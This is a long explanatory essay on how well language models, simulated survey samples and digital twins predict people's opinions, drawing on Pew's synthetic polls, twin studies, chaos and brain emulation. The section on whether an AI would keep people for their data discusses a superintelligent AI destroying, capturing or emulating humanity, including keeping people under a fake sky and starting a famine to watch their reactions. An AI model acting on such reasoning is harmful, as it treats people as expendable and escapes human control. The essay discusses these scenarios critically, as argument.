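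Statisticians face the same choice when they fill gaps in a dataset. *Imputation under the normal linear normal*, from a textbook on missing data, distinguishes "predict" from "predict + noise". Random draws are better if the council wants to know how many people strongly oppose the closure, provided the model's probabilities are right. If they are wrong, the draws will have a realistic-looking spread around the wrong answer.

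Language models don't behave like ideal predictors. Suchecki and Florès gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, each respondent's 31 attributes and asked the models the 15 attitude questions. The models' answers correlated 0.28 and 0.26 with the respondents' own. At correlations that low, point predictions from an ideal predictor would have 7 or 8 per cent of the variance of the human answers, but the models' answers had 87 and 62 per cent.

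Most of this spread seems to come from GPT-5-mini exaggerating what the attributes imply, rather than from random variation. When it answered the same questions for the same person again, its answers varied, but this variation was only 12 per cent of the human variance that the attributes left unexplained. For example, on a question about how far people felt personally responsible for reducing climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers but only 25 per cent of the predictable part of the human answers, for which a person's country mattered more.

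Using the same attributes, the regression did much better than either language model, reaching a correlation of 0.44. So the data contained information that the language models did not use, and better models could presumably recover it. But to fit the regression, somebody first had to ask thousands of people those same questions.

A model may also give no sign that it lacks data. For each question, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. The variation that the attributes explained fell by about half, and the model relied more on the remaining attributes, but its answers didn't indicate that anything was missing. They recorded only the answers, so the model might have reported more uncertainty if they had asked it for probabilities.

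### Are people unpredictable in principle?

Some writers argue that people are unpredictable whatever data a model has. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because history depends on the growth of knowledge, and people can't know today what they will discover tomorrow.

This does show that nobody can predict the content of their own next discovery, since predicting it would mean making it. But a teacher can often predict what a student is about to discover, because the teacher already knows it. Popper's argument therefore limits a model only when an idea is new to the model as well. It has little bearing on predicting how the pharmacist will rank three options that the council has already written down. It matters more for questions that nobody can pose yet. In 1990, neither a model of parents nor the parents themselves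 could have predicted what parents would think about smartphones in classrooms. Live people have the advantage that researchers can still ask them once smartphones exist.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running every step. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. For some rules, the millionth row seems impossible to find without working through the rows before it. *AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, suggests that human society is probably irreducible too, so an AI would have to trace every interaction to know what people will do.

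Nobody has proved that human judgement is irreducible, and the essay claims only that this seems likely. Even if it is, irreducibility limits how fast a judgement can be predicted, not how much information a model can contain. A fast enough computer with a complete description of the starting point could still run all the steps. A process that is irreducible in detail can also be easy to predict roughly. For example, we can predict that water in a kettle will boil at about 100°C without following every molecule.

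The same essay appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. It suggests that no program much shorter than a person's life could reproduce that life. That may be true, but a council that asks a yes/no question is asking for at most one bit of information about that life.

### Chaos in the brain

The argument from chaos has more evidence behind it. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so better measurements improve forecasts only a little. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days become worse than guessing from a location's historical climate. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that during an epileptic seizure the brain's dynamics lose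 one bit of predictability every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the brain 1,000 times more precisely, which provides about ten extra bits, would extend a forecast by three to five seconds.

Seizures are an unusually clear case of chaos in the brain. Single neurons can also behave chaotically in conditions similar to those in living animals. In one experiment, a retina's response to a flashing light was regular at low frequencies but became chaotic above 15 flashes per second. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit recognises a smell. Researchers still disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole human brain show chaos or some kind of noise.

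AI Impacts calls the strong claim that nobody can predict human behaviour in the long run "clearly false", because people do predict some of it long in advance. But it thinks some important part of the brain is probably sometimes chaotic. Nobody has shown how much this matters for preferences, but the Twin-2K-500 retests provide a rough check. People's answers mostly stayed close to their earlier ones, despite any chaos in their brains in between.

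Chaotic systems often have predictable statistics. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next June can still say how much rain usually falls in June. A model might similarly predict how often the pharmacist would say yes without predicting her answer on a particular Tuesday. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some complicated kinds of chaos, the statistics themselves shift unpredictably. A chance conversation that turns someone into a lifelong campaigner might shift the statistics of that person's opinions in this way.

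Chaos also affects real people's judgements. If a tiny fluctuation determines whether the pharmacist says yes or no on Tuesday, asking her then teaches the council little that will still be true on Wednesday. Asking her has an advantage over simulating her if the fluctuation leads to something that lasts, such as a new idea or a changed mind. Chaos is therefore a better argument against relying on simulated people for inventions than against using them to predict a vote.

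Chaos in the brain might also be part of how people think. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational study in which two of the institute's neuroscientists suggested that chaos could help brains calculate probabilities. If so, a model that smoothed out the chaos would leave out something useful, although random numbers might do the same job.

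### The trouble with an exact copy

Chaos is a bigger obstacle to whole-brain simulation than to surveys. Researchers would like to simulate a brain by replacing each neuron with a simple model that has a few variables. Heninger and Johnson argue that no simple model will be good enough if the neuron itself is chaotic in one of the complicated ways. Researchers would then have to simulate its proteins, and perhaps even their atoms. But this matters only if the simulation has to give the exact answer the pharmacist would have given at that moment. If the simulation used random numbers in place of the chaos, it might give an answer she could equally well have given. For most purposes, this would be as good as asking her on a different day.

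A more detailed simulation creates the moral problem that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid by using models that are not sentient. Nick Bostrom uses "mind crime" for harm to conscious minds inside a computer, for example by an AI that simulates people to study them and then deletes them. *AI Needs Us?* quotes the novelist Iain M. Banks on a similar idea, which his characters call the simming problem. In his story, useful predictions sometimes require simulating people so realistically that they hope and suffer as real people do, and switching them off amounts to genocide.

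Anyone who wants to replace people with emulations faces a dilemma. A coarse emulation leaves something out, while an exact one is arguably a thinking person, in which case consulting it doesn't replace human judgement.

An exact emulation would lose no information. If D includes the complete state of the pharmacist's brain, and the emulation receives the same question in the same circumstances, then only noise remains unknown, and the claim that emulation is worse than live judgement fails. But the council now has two people to consider, the pharmacist and the emulation, and has avoided only the effort of contacting the pharmacist.

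Keeping the circumstances the same is also difficult. A copy that knows it is inside a computer doesn't need medicines from the shopping street, and it may care much more about whether anyone will switch it off. To get the pharmacist's answer, the council would have to hide this from the copy, which makes the moral problem worse. If the town spends a month debating the closure, the pharmacist will hear arguments from her neighbours that the copy won't, unless the council simulates the neighbours as well.

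One can also reject the dilemma by denying that accurate prediction requires an exact copy. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that efficient reasoning about a complicated event usually doesn't resemble a detailed simulation of it, partly because a good reasoner has to keep track of many possible outcomes. The regression on 31 attributes predicts attitudes to some extent, and nobody thinks it is conscious. A much better predictor of yes/no answers might not be conscious either.

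This argument seems persuasive for preferences among listed options, but less so for perspectives. To predict what the pharmacist would come up with after a week of hard thought, a model may have to do much of the same thinking. Nobody knows how much of that thinking a model could do before it contained someone who could be harmed.

### Would an AI keep people for their data?

The main argument of *AI Needs Us?* is that a superintelligent AI would probably preserve people so that it could observe them. In this argument, the AI would want to learn as much as possible, and because it couldn't simulate humanity perfectly, it would lose a source of knowledge if it destroyed humanity.

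One commenter replied that the AI would learn more digits of pi by turning everything, including people, into computers. The essay's author answered that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. But unpredictability doesn't make data valuable. A long record of coin tosses is about as complex, by Kolmogorov's measure, as a record of its length can be, but there is almost nothing to learn from it.

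The value of information to an AI depends on what it is trying to do. The AI in the earlier example left the street open, for a value of 0, despite a 70 per cent chance that the reflecting person would rate closure at 10. If it could learn her verdict first, it would close the street in the 70 per cent of cases where she approved, for an average value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so learning her verdict is worth 7 to this AI. An AI that doesn't care what she thinks would gain nothing from learning it, unless her behaviour could interfere with its plans.

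So the argument works best for an AI whose goals already depend on human judgement, because it has good reason to ask people what they want. But if its designers managed to give it such goals, it would probably protect people even if it didn't need their data.

A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate public support for a policy to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of a million would narrow that to about 0.1. An AI that needed only averages would therefore gain little from observing the other eight billion. Another commenter argued that the AI would need real humans only until it had calibrated its simulations. The essay's best answer is that rare events, such as a single unexpected invention or cultural change, could throw off a coarse model. That is a reason to keep a large and varied population, and to keep observing it.

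Even then, people would have to be the best source of data the AI could get from the same resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that, for almost any set of values, some other kind of mind would be more interesting to study than a human. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point about trade, since a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. Horses lost most of their economic uses but survived because some people like having them around.

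If the AI does find human data valuable, though, it might just store a record of people's brains and occasionally run emulations of them in a controlled setting. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this possibility mostly unhappy. The AI has some reason to leave people free, because captives behave differently from free people, but it could get much the same data from people who only believe they are free. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where real humans live ordinary lives under a fake sky. An AI that kept people this way might also start a famine on one planet to see how people there reacted.

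## Simulated survey samples compared with real ones

Nobody can copy a brain yet, so simulating a public requires language models prompted with personas. Since 2023, researchers have compared the resulting samples with real surveys. The samples' accuracy depends heavily on what researchers ask them to predict.

Simulating survey samples became popular with a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, they wrote descriptions of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had a language model predict how each one voted. The predictions were correct 90 per cent of the time. Argyle and colleagues hoped to find that a model given a description of a group reproduces the real group's pattern of answers, which they called "algorithmic fidelity".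 But the votes dated from 2012 to 2020, so the model's training data may have included information about those elections, and an American's vote is easy to guess from the party she supports.

But Santurkar and colleagues, also in 2023, found that these techniques work much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others. Bisbee then compared ChatGPT's answers with the 2016–2020 edition of the same election survey. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied less, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed significantly from the real ones. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) note that later papers have mostly cited this work as evidence that language models reproduce headline opinion well. Those citations are accurate about the averages but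 omit Bisbee's other findings.

### Pew's fifteen thousand twins

The largest recent test is by Pew Research Center, which built digital twins from three surveys of its American Trends Panel. It made 6,700 twins for the January 2026 survey, 3,398 for the March survey and 4,981 for the April survey. Each twin answered in the same language as its human counterpart and saw the questions in the same order. All the twins ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. For the March and April surveys, Pew started running the twins the day after the real people had finished.

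Pew Research Center found that simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of them. Human surveys contain errors too, but Mercer and Lau found an error of only 2.6 points for panels recruited at random, so those errors can't explain much of the gap.

The twins did worse for some groups than for others. According to Pew Research Center, the average error was 11.9 points for college graduates, 12.5 for white adults, 13.6 for Democrats, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 15.1 for Black adults and 16.1 for Republicans (the party figures include people who only lean towards a party). The human figures are noisier for small groups, which inflates the errors for those groups somewhat, but that can't explain the Republican figure, because Republicans make up a large part of the panel.

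Pew's design probably makes the model look worse at predicting totals than it could be. Pew acknowledges that asking a language model directly what percentage of Americans would give each answer is generally more accurate. It chose individual twins to see which groups and questions went wrong, and because individuals' answers always add up to consistent totals. Pew also has a stake in the outcome, since it has committed to surveys answered by real people (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Still, its published tables are detailed enough for readers to judge the errors themselves, and it grants that AI may get better at imitating people's answers.

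### Too much agreement

The simulated Americans agreed with each other far more than real ones do. When Pew Research Center asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 42 per cent of adults answered China, 24 per cent said both benefit equally, 19 per cent weren't sure and 10 per cent answered the United States. Of the simulated Americans, 98 per cent answered China.

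This may be because the model gives each twin the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random in proportion to its probability. If "China" is the most common answer among nearly every type of person, the model will give that answer for nearly every twin, although more than half of real people would answer something else. The poll results would then be wrong even if the model had accurately estimated how common each answer is.

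But some of the errors must have another cause. For example, 77 per cent of the twins thought that Canada had been getting weaker, compared with 23 per cent of real adults. On a question with three or four possible answers, an answer that 23 per cent of people give can't be the most common one, so the model seems to have been wrong about public opinion here.

On 47 per cent of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose. This never happened in the human surveys. It affected questions about daily life as well as politics. A health service that relied on the twins would conclude that no adults have daily trouble falling asleep, when 6 per cent do.

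The twins also exaggerated differences between groups and erased differences within them. Pew Research Center found that 97 per cent of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42 per cent of real ones. Among other adults, the figures were 22 per cent for the twins and 25 per cent for real people. The gap between the two groups was therefore 75 points in the simulation, compared with 17 in reality.

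National totals can hide an error like this. If Hispanic adults are a sixth of the population, the national figures come to about 28 per cent for real people and 35 per cent for twins. Someone who checked only those totals would find a 7-point error and would not know that it came from a 55-point error for one group. The twins also fitted party stereotypes more closely than real people did. Among Democrats, 86 per cent of the twins and 45 per cent of the real people thought having billionaires was bad for the country. Among Republicans, 95 per cent of the twins had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58 per cent of the real people.

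The twins also expressed less uncertainty than people did and answered more factual questions correctly. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that on opinion questions with a "not sure" option, people chose it 16 per cent of the time and the twins 4 per cent. Pew had told the twins that it was realistic for them not to know things. On 13 factual questions, people were right about half the time and the twins about 80 per cent of the time. On one of these, 98 per cent of the twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52 per cent of people.

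When a twin didn't give the correct answer, it almost always chose "not sure", whereas real people often chose a wrong answer. A survey of twins like these would therefore probably not reveal a misunderstanding, for example if a fifth of residents wrongly believed that the council had already decided to close the shopping street.

### Opinions about recent events

In January 2026, 37 per cent of American adults approved of President Trump's performance, and by April this had fallen to 34 per cent. Among Pew Research Center's simulated twins, approval was 46 per cent both times. Real approval had last been about that high in February 2025, at the start of his second term. The twins of Democrats nearly matched real Democrats, but 88 per cent of the Republican twins approved in April, compared with 69 per cent of real Republicans.

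The twins also overestimated approval of the American strikes on Iran in the war that began on 28 February. They put it at 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent among real people. Among Republicans, the figures were 93 and 67 per cent.

Correcting this by lowering the simulated Republicans' support for whatever the administration does would increase the error on another current issue. Only 35 per cent of the Republican twins thought it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces while working, compared with 67 per cent of real Republicans.

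Stale training data explain some of these misses, but probably not most of the overall error. Pew had asked more than 120 of its questions in earlier years, so the model could have learned from a long record of results. The average error on those questions was 12 points, the same as for the whole set, regardless of how much opinion had changed. The April survey was the furthest from the model's training cutoff but had the lowest average error of the three.

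### Changing the model

Pew also gave the January survey to twins that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Their average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026). The two models were accurate on almost entirely different questions. In the GPT-5.1 results, 100 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70 per cent in the Opus results and 69 per cent in the real survey. But on whether most big issues have clear solutions, 56 per cent of real respondents thought they do, compared with 57 per cent in the GPT-5.1 results and 25 per cent in the Opus results.

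GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale and Opus those in the middle, so averaging the two sometimes comes very close to the human result. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65 per cent approved of him very strongly. Opus estimated 46 per cent and GPT-5.1 estimated 88, for an average of 67. But 84 per cent of these voters approved of him either strongly or not so strongly, and the two models estimated 99 and 97 per cent. Averaging can't remove an error that both models share, and a pollster with no human results wouldn't know which errors were shared.

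Pew accepts that newer models than these may make smaller errors. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, used one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, to predict the November 2026 Senate races in 14 competitive states. It created 1,000 personas for each state and fixed its predictions five weeks before the vote. The simulated samples missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4 points, measured by root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The simulation predicted the winner correctly in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls in 10.

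That is a much better result than in Pew's study, though with only 14 races the gap could partly be luck. The two studies also asked different questions, and votes are easier to predict than most opinions. Verasight had adjusted its personas to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures for party identification, so the forecast still depended on surveying real people. The personas got the direction of most differences between groups right but made the differences too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

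More detailed personas don't reliably make simulated samples more accurate. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave its personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. They predicted a more Democratic vote for the House of Representatives than personas with only demographic details did. That was the direction the polls suggested, but the predicted Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The polling average may have been too low, since polls in Verasight's Senate races underestimated the Democratic margin by 3.8 points, but an error of that size would explain less than half of the 10-point gap.

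Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gave GPT-5 real people's voting records and their answers to a related question. The model's predictions still didn't consistently match the surveys, and the extra information sometimes made them less accurate. An ideal predictor never does worse on average when it gets more data, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. So in those cases the problem was how the model used the data.

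### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used 20 online choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, who picked one of two policy proposals each time. The researchers then told language models a person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and had them make the same choices. They used nine models for Chile and three of those nine for France and Brazil, all from families that anyone can download.

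In Chile, the models picked the same proposal as the person between 51 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also built simple statistical predictors from each Chilean's first 18 choices and tested them on the last two.

| Predictor | Correct on the last two choices |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Language models | 53.0–61.4% |
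| The proposal that is more popular overall | 67.9% |
| Popularity plus the person's demographic details | 68.7% |

The popularity predictor beat every language model, even though it treats everyone the same. Adding demographic details improved it by less than one percentage point. So the language models fell short mainly in predicting which proposals Chileans liked overall, not in predicting how individuals differed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the predictors had learned from over 35,000 real choices by the same people and the language models had learned from none. But someone who replaces a survey with a language model would not have those choices either.

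To measure variety, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed people and proposals on a two-dimensional map based on the people's choices. They did the same for the simulated people and used the proposals to align the maps. The variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the real value, which is a ratio of standard deviations of roughly 0.06 to 0.32. When they repeated the fitting from different starting points, the simulated variance was below the human variance in all 270 comparisons.

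Some of this under-dispersion was inevitable. Even the best predictions vary less than real answers when they are based on little information, and these models had only age, sex and a number on a political scale. The models were also fairly small. A commercial model given longer descriptions might produce more variety, though Pew's twins had much longer descriptions and still left many answer options unused.

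Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3 and 31.2 per cent of the models' choices. Order affects real people too, which is one reason pollsters randomise it. A pollster who used one of these models without randomising the order could report a preference that was only an effect of that order.

Small changes in wording mattered about as much. One model at first divided the Chilean proposals between left and right in roughly the opposite way from real Chileans, with a correlation of −0.44. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" in the prompt changed the correlation to 0.41. But agreement with real people's choices rose by only about 4 percentage points, and the variance of the simulated people, already just 6.2 per cent of the human value, fell to 1.6 per cent.

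### Predicting what changes people's minds

Language models do much better at predicting the results of experiments. Suppose the council wants to know whether a leaflet about air pollution makes residents more willing to close the street. It sends the leaflet to a random half of them and compares support in the two halves. The difference is the average treatment effect, which two models then predict.

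| | Support without leaflet | Support with leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Model A | 52% | 58% | +6 |
| Model B | 43% | 43% | 0 |

Model A overstates support by 12 points, as much as Pew's twins missed by on average, but it gets the effect exactly right because the error is the same in both halves:

predicted effect = real effect + (error with leaflet − error without leaflet).

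Model B predicts overall support correctly, at 43 per cent, but misses the effect completely. A model can therefore predict the average well without predicting effects well, and vice versa.

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate responses in each condition and used the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, as good as or better than that of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. A later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland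 University of Technology, reports that *Nature* published it.

This is the best evidence for simulated samples. GPT-4 is old now, and a council with ten draft leaflets could reasonably use a newer model to decide which three to test on residents.

The result is less useful for predicting how many people a leaflet would persuade, because a model that tripled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. A model can also achieve a correlation across many experiments largely by distinguishing those with big effects from those with small ones, which is easier than ranking ten similar leaflets. The average effect also doesn't show who changed their mind. An effect of 6 points could mean the leaflet persuaded 6 per cent of residents and put nobody off, or persuaded 16 per cent and put off 10 per cent.

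Trying to improve such predictions can also make them worse. Before running its experiment, a council can only choose a prompt by checking which one best reproduces the answers of people who haven't seen the leaflet. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested this way of choosing prompts with three language models, and the predictions of treatment effects got worse. Prompts that included a few examples had the smallest errors on people's answers, so they would have looked like the best choice.

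### Predicting which products people want

Market researchers often need a ranking more than a percentage. The personal-care company Colgate-Palmolive and the data science consultancy PyMC Labs tested simulated customers using 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed product (Popular AI, 2026, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*).

When GPT-4o played a customer and answered with a single number, it favoured the middle of the scale. The similarity between its distribution of ratings and the human one was only 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then had it write the customer's reaction in words instead. A second model compared this text with five reference sentences, one for each rating, and turned the similarities into probabilities. If the customer likes the flavour but finds the price a bit high, the probabilities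 for ratings 1 to 5 might be 5, 20, 45, 25 and 5 per cent, for an average rating of 3.05. This method raised the similarity to the human distribution to 0.88, because it keeps the uncertainty that a single number loses.

The study's best-known result is that simulated customers reached 90 per cent of human reliability. To set the human benchmark, the researchers repeatedly split the real respondents into two groups and calculated how well the groups' average product ratings correlated. The simulated averages had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones, about 90 per cent of the benchmark, which must therefore have been about 0.80. Each survey had only about 163 people, so equal groups would have had about 80 each. The score is impressive, but it is relative to fairly small panels. It also concerns what people said they might buy, and the study didn't check whether anyone bought anything.

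In the same study, one set of simulated answers had a realistic distribution but contained little information about which products people preferred. When the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash and left out the customers' age, income and other details, the distribution's similarity to the human one was high, at 0.91. But the simulated customers' score for ranking the products fell from about 92 per cent of the human benchmark to about 50 per cent. The average human ratings were all close to 4, so a model could match the usual shape of the answers for every product while hardly distinguishing good products from bad ones.

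The researchers had also adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys. A company with a similar product could probably use the method to discard its weakest ideas. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for a new type of product or a proposal to close a street.

### Training a model on survey results

Most of these studies used models as their developers released them. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on real surveys so that the probability it gives each answer matches the share of people who chose it. A common penalty for mismatches, which Catt also uses for forecasters, is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. The penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people chose, so this training directly penalizes one of the worst faults in Pew's twins.

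A model specialised in this way may not learn how people will answer new questions. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia cite earlier work in which such models improved on some totals but still struggled with questions and countries that were not in their training data. This would be expected if much of the improvement comes from learning how people tend to use survey scales and how they feel about topics that other surveys have already covered.

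Fine-tuning therefore seems most useful for questions that resemble many earlier ones. If a hundred other towns have surveyed their residents about closing a street to cars, a model trained on the results could give the council a decent first estimate, which a small local survey could check. The model would have much less relevant data for a proposal that no town has tried.

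## Digital twins compared with the individuals they copy

A digital twin has to give one particular person's answers, so its errors matter even if they would cancel out in a survey's totals. Researchers can measure its accuracy by asking people and their twins the same new questions.

### Building a twin

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. It followed an existing script, which asks people for their life stories and covers topics such as arrests among their family and friends, and it improvised follow-up questions. Each twin's prompt contains the person's full interview transcript, which averages about 6,500 words.

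*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours, over four sessions, answering questions about their background, personality and attitudes to money, and taking tests of reasoning and numeracy. The twin's prompt contains the questions and the person's answers as plain text. It leaves out the answers to 17 tasks, mostly famous experiments on biases in human judgement, which the twins had to predict. Participants repeated these tasks in the last session.

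Changing how the twins were built made little difference. Toubia and colleagues tried different language models, summaries in place of full answers, instructions to reason before answering, and some fine-tuning. Every version scored between 68 and 72 per cent.

### What 85 and 88 per cent mean

The questionnaire twins' 88 per cent compares their accuracy of 71.7 per cent with people's own consistency of 81.7. But random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, which is already 72 per cent of what people achieved. So the useful part of this scale runs from 72 to 100, and the twins covered a bit more than half of it:

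(71.7 − 59.2) ÷ (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56.

The interview study's 85 per cent comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to run the twins. In this version, twins built from interviews gave the same answer as the person they copied 69.4 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers after two weeks 79.5 per cent of the time, so the twins' relative accuracy was 87 per cent. However, giving everybody the most common answer to each question, which requires no information about the individual, was right 59.3 per cent of the time, for a relative accuracy of 75 per cent.

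Prompts with only demographic details got 60.4 per cent right, hardly better than knowing nothing about the person. The interviews closed about half of the gap between knowing nothing about a person and matching the consistency of her own answers. Adding her answers to other survey questions raised the twins' score to 72.8 per cent, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. These twins clearly contain information about individuals, but much less than a score of 85 or 90 per cent suggests.

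### New questions for the same people

Both of these studies tested twins mostly on well-known surveys and experiments, which the language models may have seen in training. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues invited the people whom the questionnaire twins copied to take part in 19 further studies, many of them with new questions and materials. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their main measures before collecting any data. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

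| What the prompt contained | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that the average twin missed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given no information about the person missed by about 1.6 points. The difference in accuracy between twins built from 500 answers and twins built from 14 demographic details was too small to distinguish from chance.

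Personal data did clearly improve the twins' correlations, but 0.20 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal data scored above zero because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question.) The twins' average answer also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

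Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they found was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Correlations varied widely around the average. For ratings of how much people felt a lack of control, personal data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56. Twins did worse on politics and on questions where one answer makes a person look good.

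### High across questions, zero across people

Results like these seem hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm about twins. Part of the explanation is that some studies calculate correlations across questions, which makes the twins look more accurate than they are. In the invented example below, three residents rate three council proposals from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the person's rating, then the twin's.

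| | Nurse | Plumber | Librarian | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the bins every week | 7, 6 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| Close the street to cars | 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| Double the parking charges | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation across questions** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | |

The rows show that the twins can't tell the residents apart. On closing the street, the plumber is keener than the nurse, but their twins give the same rating. The columns don't reveal this problem. The nurse likes regular bin collection much more than higher parking charges, and so does her twin, which gives a correlation of 0.90. But everyone prefers bin collection to parking charges, so a single model of a typical resident would do about as well. Individual accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. It is a respectable 0.83, because every twin misses every rating by exactly one point.

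Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated its correlations across questions, while they calculated theirs across people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds from the same data. They gave the questionnaire twins' prompts to several other language models and found medium to large correlations across questions. Across people, the correlations were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

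The personality results in the interview study show the same thing. On five personality traits, the scores of twins with only demographic details correlated at 0.73 with people's own scores. But the twins' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as the error from predicting the sample's average score for everyone.

A company choosing which of ten products to develop can use a model that predicts only how answers differ between questions, though it doesn't need twins for that. If a council wants to know which residents will object to closing a street, it needs a model that predicts how people differ on the same question. The difference between correlation across questions and correlation across people explains much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic studies of twins, but not why personal data raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on the General Social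 Survey and by almost nothing in the mega-study.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the twins' errors. Park and colleagues later checked for the same patterns in their own twins, using a newer model and different data.

The twins showed too little individuality. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a seven-point scale, the twins' answers were on average 1.5 points from those of the people they copied, but only 1.05 points from those of a model with no personal data. In the interview study, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70 per cent of the human value when the prompt contained demographics and 87 per cent when it contained interviews and surveys.

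**Stereotyping.** The average twin's answer was closer still to the answer of a model given only the person's demographic details, differing by 0.8 points. So even if the pharmacist's 500 answers showed that she was an unusual pharmacist, her twin would tend to answer like a typical woman of her age, income and politics. The later interview twins did better, agreeing with their humans 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction based on demographics.

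Even an ideal predictor stays close to the average when its data are limited, so these distances don't prove that the model misused the data. The mega-study's twins may look generic partly because 500 answers about personality and money contain little information about, for example, whether someone will share a given article.

Digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A council that used them would therefore get a more accurate picture of these residents' views than of others'. In the interview study, when the twins had rich data, their accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points between education groups and between income groups. The groups differed by more than that in how consistent people's own answers were, so some groups may give answers that are harder to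 predict.

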